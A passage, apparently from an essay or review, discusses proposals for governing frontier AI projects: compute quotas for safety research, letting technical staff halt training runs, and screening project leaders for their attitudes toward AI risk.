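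Rules about computing power avoid this problem. A government could require that 70% go to customers and 25% to published safety research, which would leave at most 5% for capability research. Inspectors would have to check how the project used its chips, but nobody would have to agree on the danger. But the limit stays the same even if the danger turns out to be greater than expected. In Gan's racing model, a common limit of 5% on capability research, with the usual 5% for safety, still leaves a 40% risk.

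Staff may notice a danger before it triggers any threshold. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run at once, with longer halts needing more senior approval. Toyota gives its factory workers a similar power to stop the production line when they suspect a fault. Under the proposed rule, the most worried staff member could force a short pause, which makes false alarms and even sabotage possible. But a false alarm delays training by only a few hours, and a leader who wants to resume must then give reasons to people outside the chain of command.

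### Choosing the leader

Screening would address the source of the problem, since the least worried people are the most likely to reach the top. One of the proposal's precedents for choosing overseers is the board that oversees safety at America's nuclear weapons facilities. The president appoints up to five members, who must be respected experts in nuclear safety. At most three can belong to one party, and the Senate must confirm them.

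AI has no equally settled body of expertise. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, and those who knew the ideas were much more worried. Choosing people who understand the arguments would therefore also mean choosing more worried people. This might correct the companies' bias or replace it with the opposite one, because people who already fear AI are more likely to study its dangers.

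A government can easily check a candidate's age, investments and forecasting record, and whether they have ever stopped a project to their own disadvantage. Successionism is much harder to detect, because a candidate who wanted the job could deny it. Hastings-Woodhouse's precedents come from nuclear safety, and nobody has tested whether any screening method would identify a leader who would stop. If a leader's private hopes can't be judged, there is more reason to give someone else the power to halt the work.
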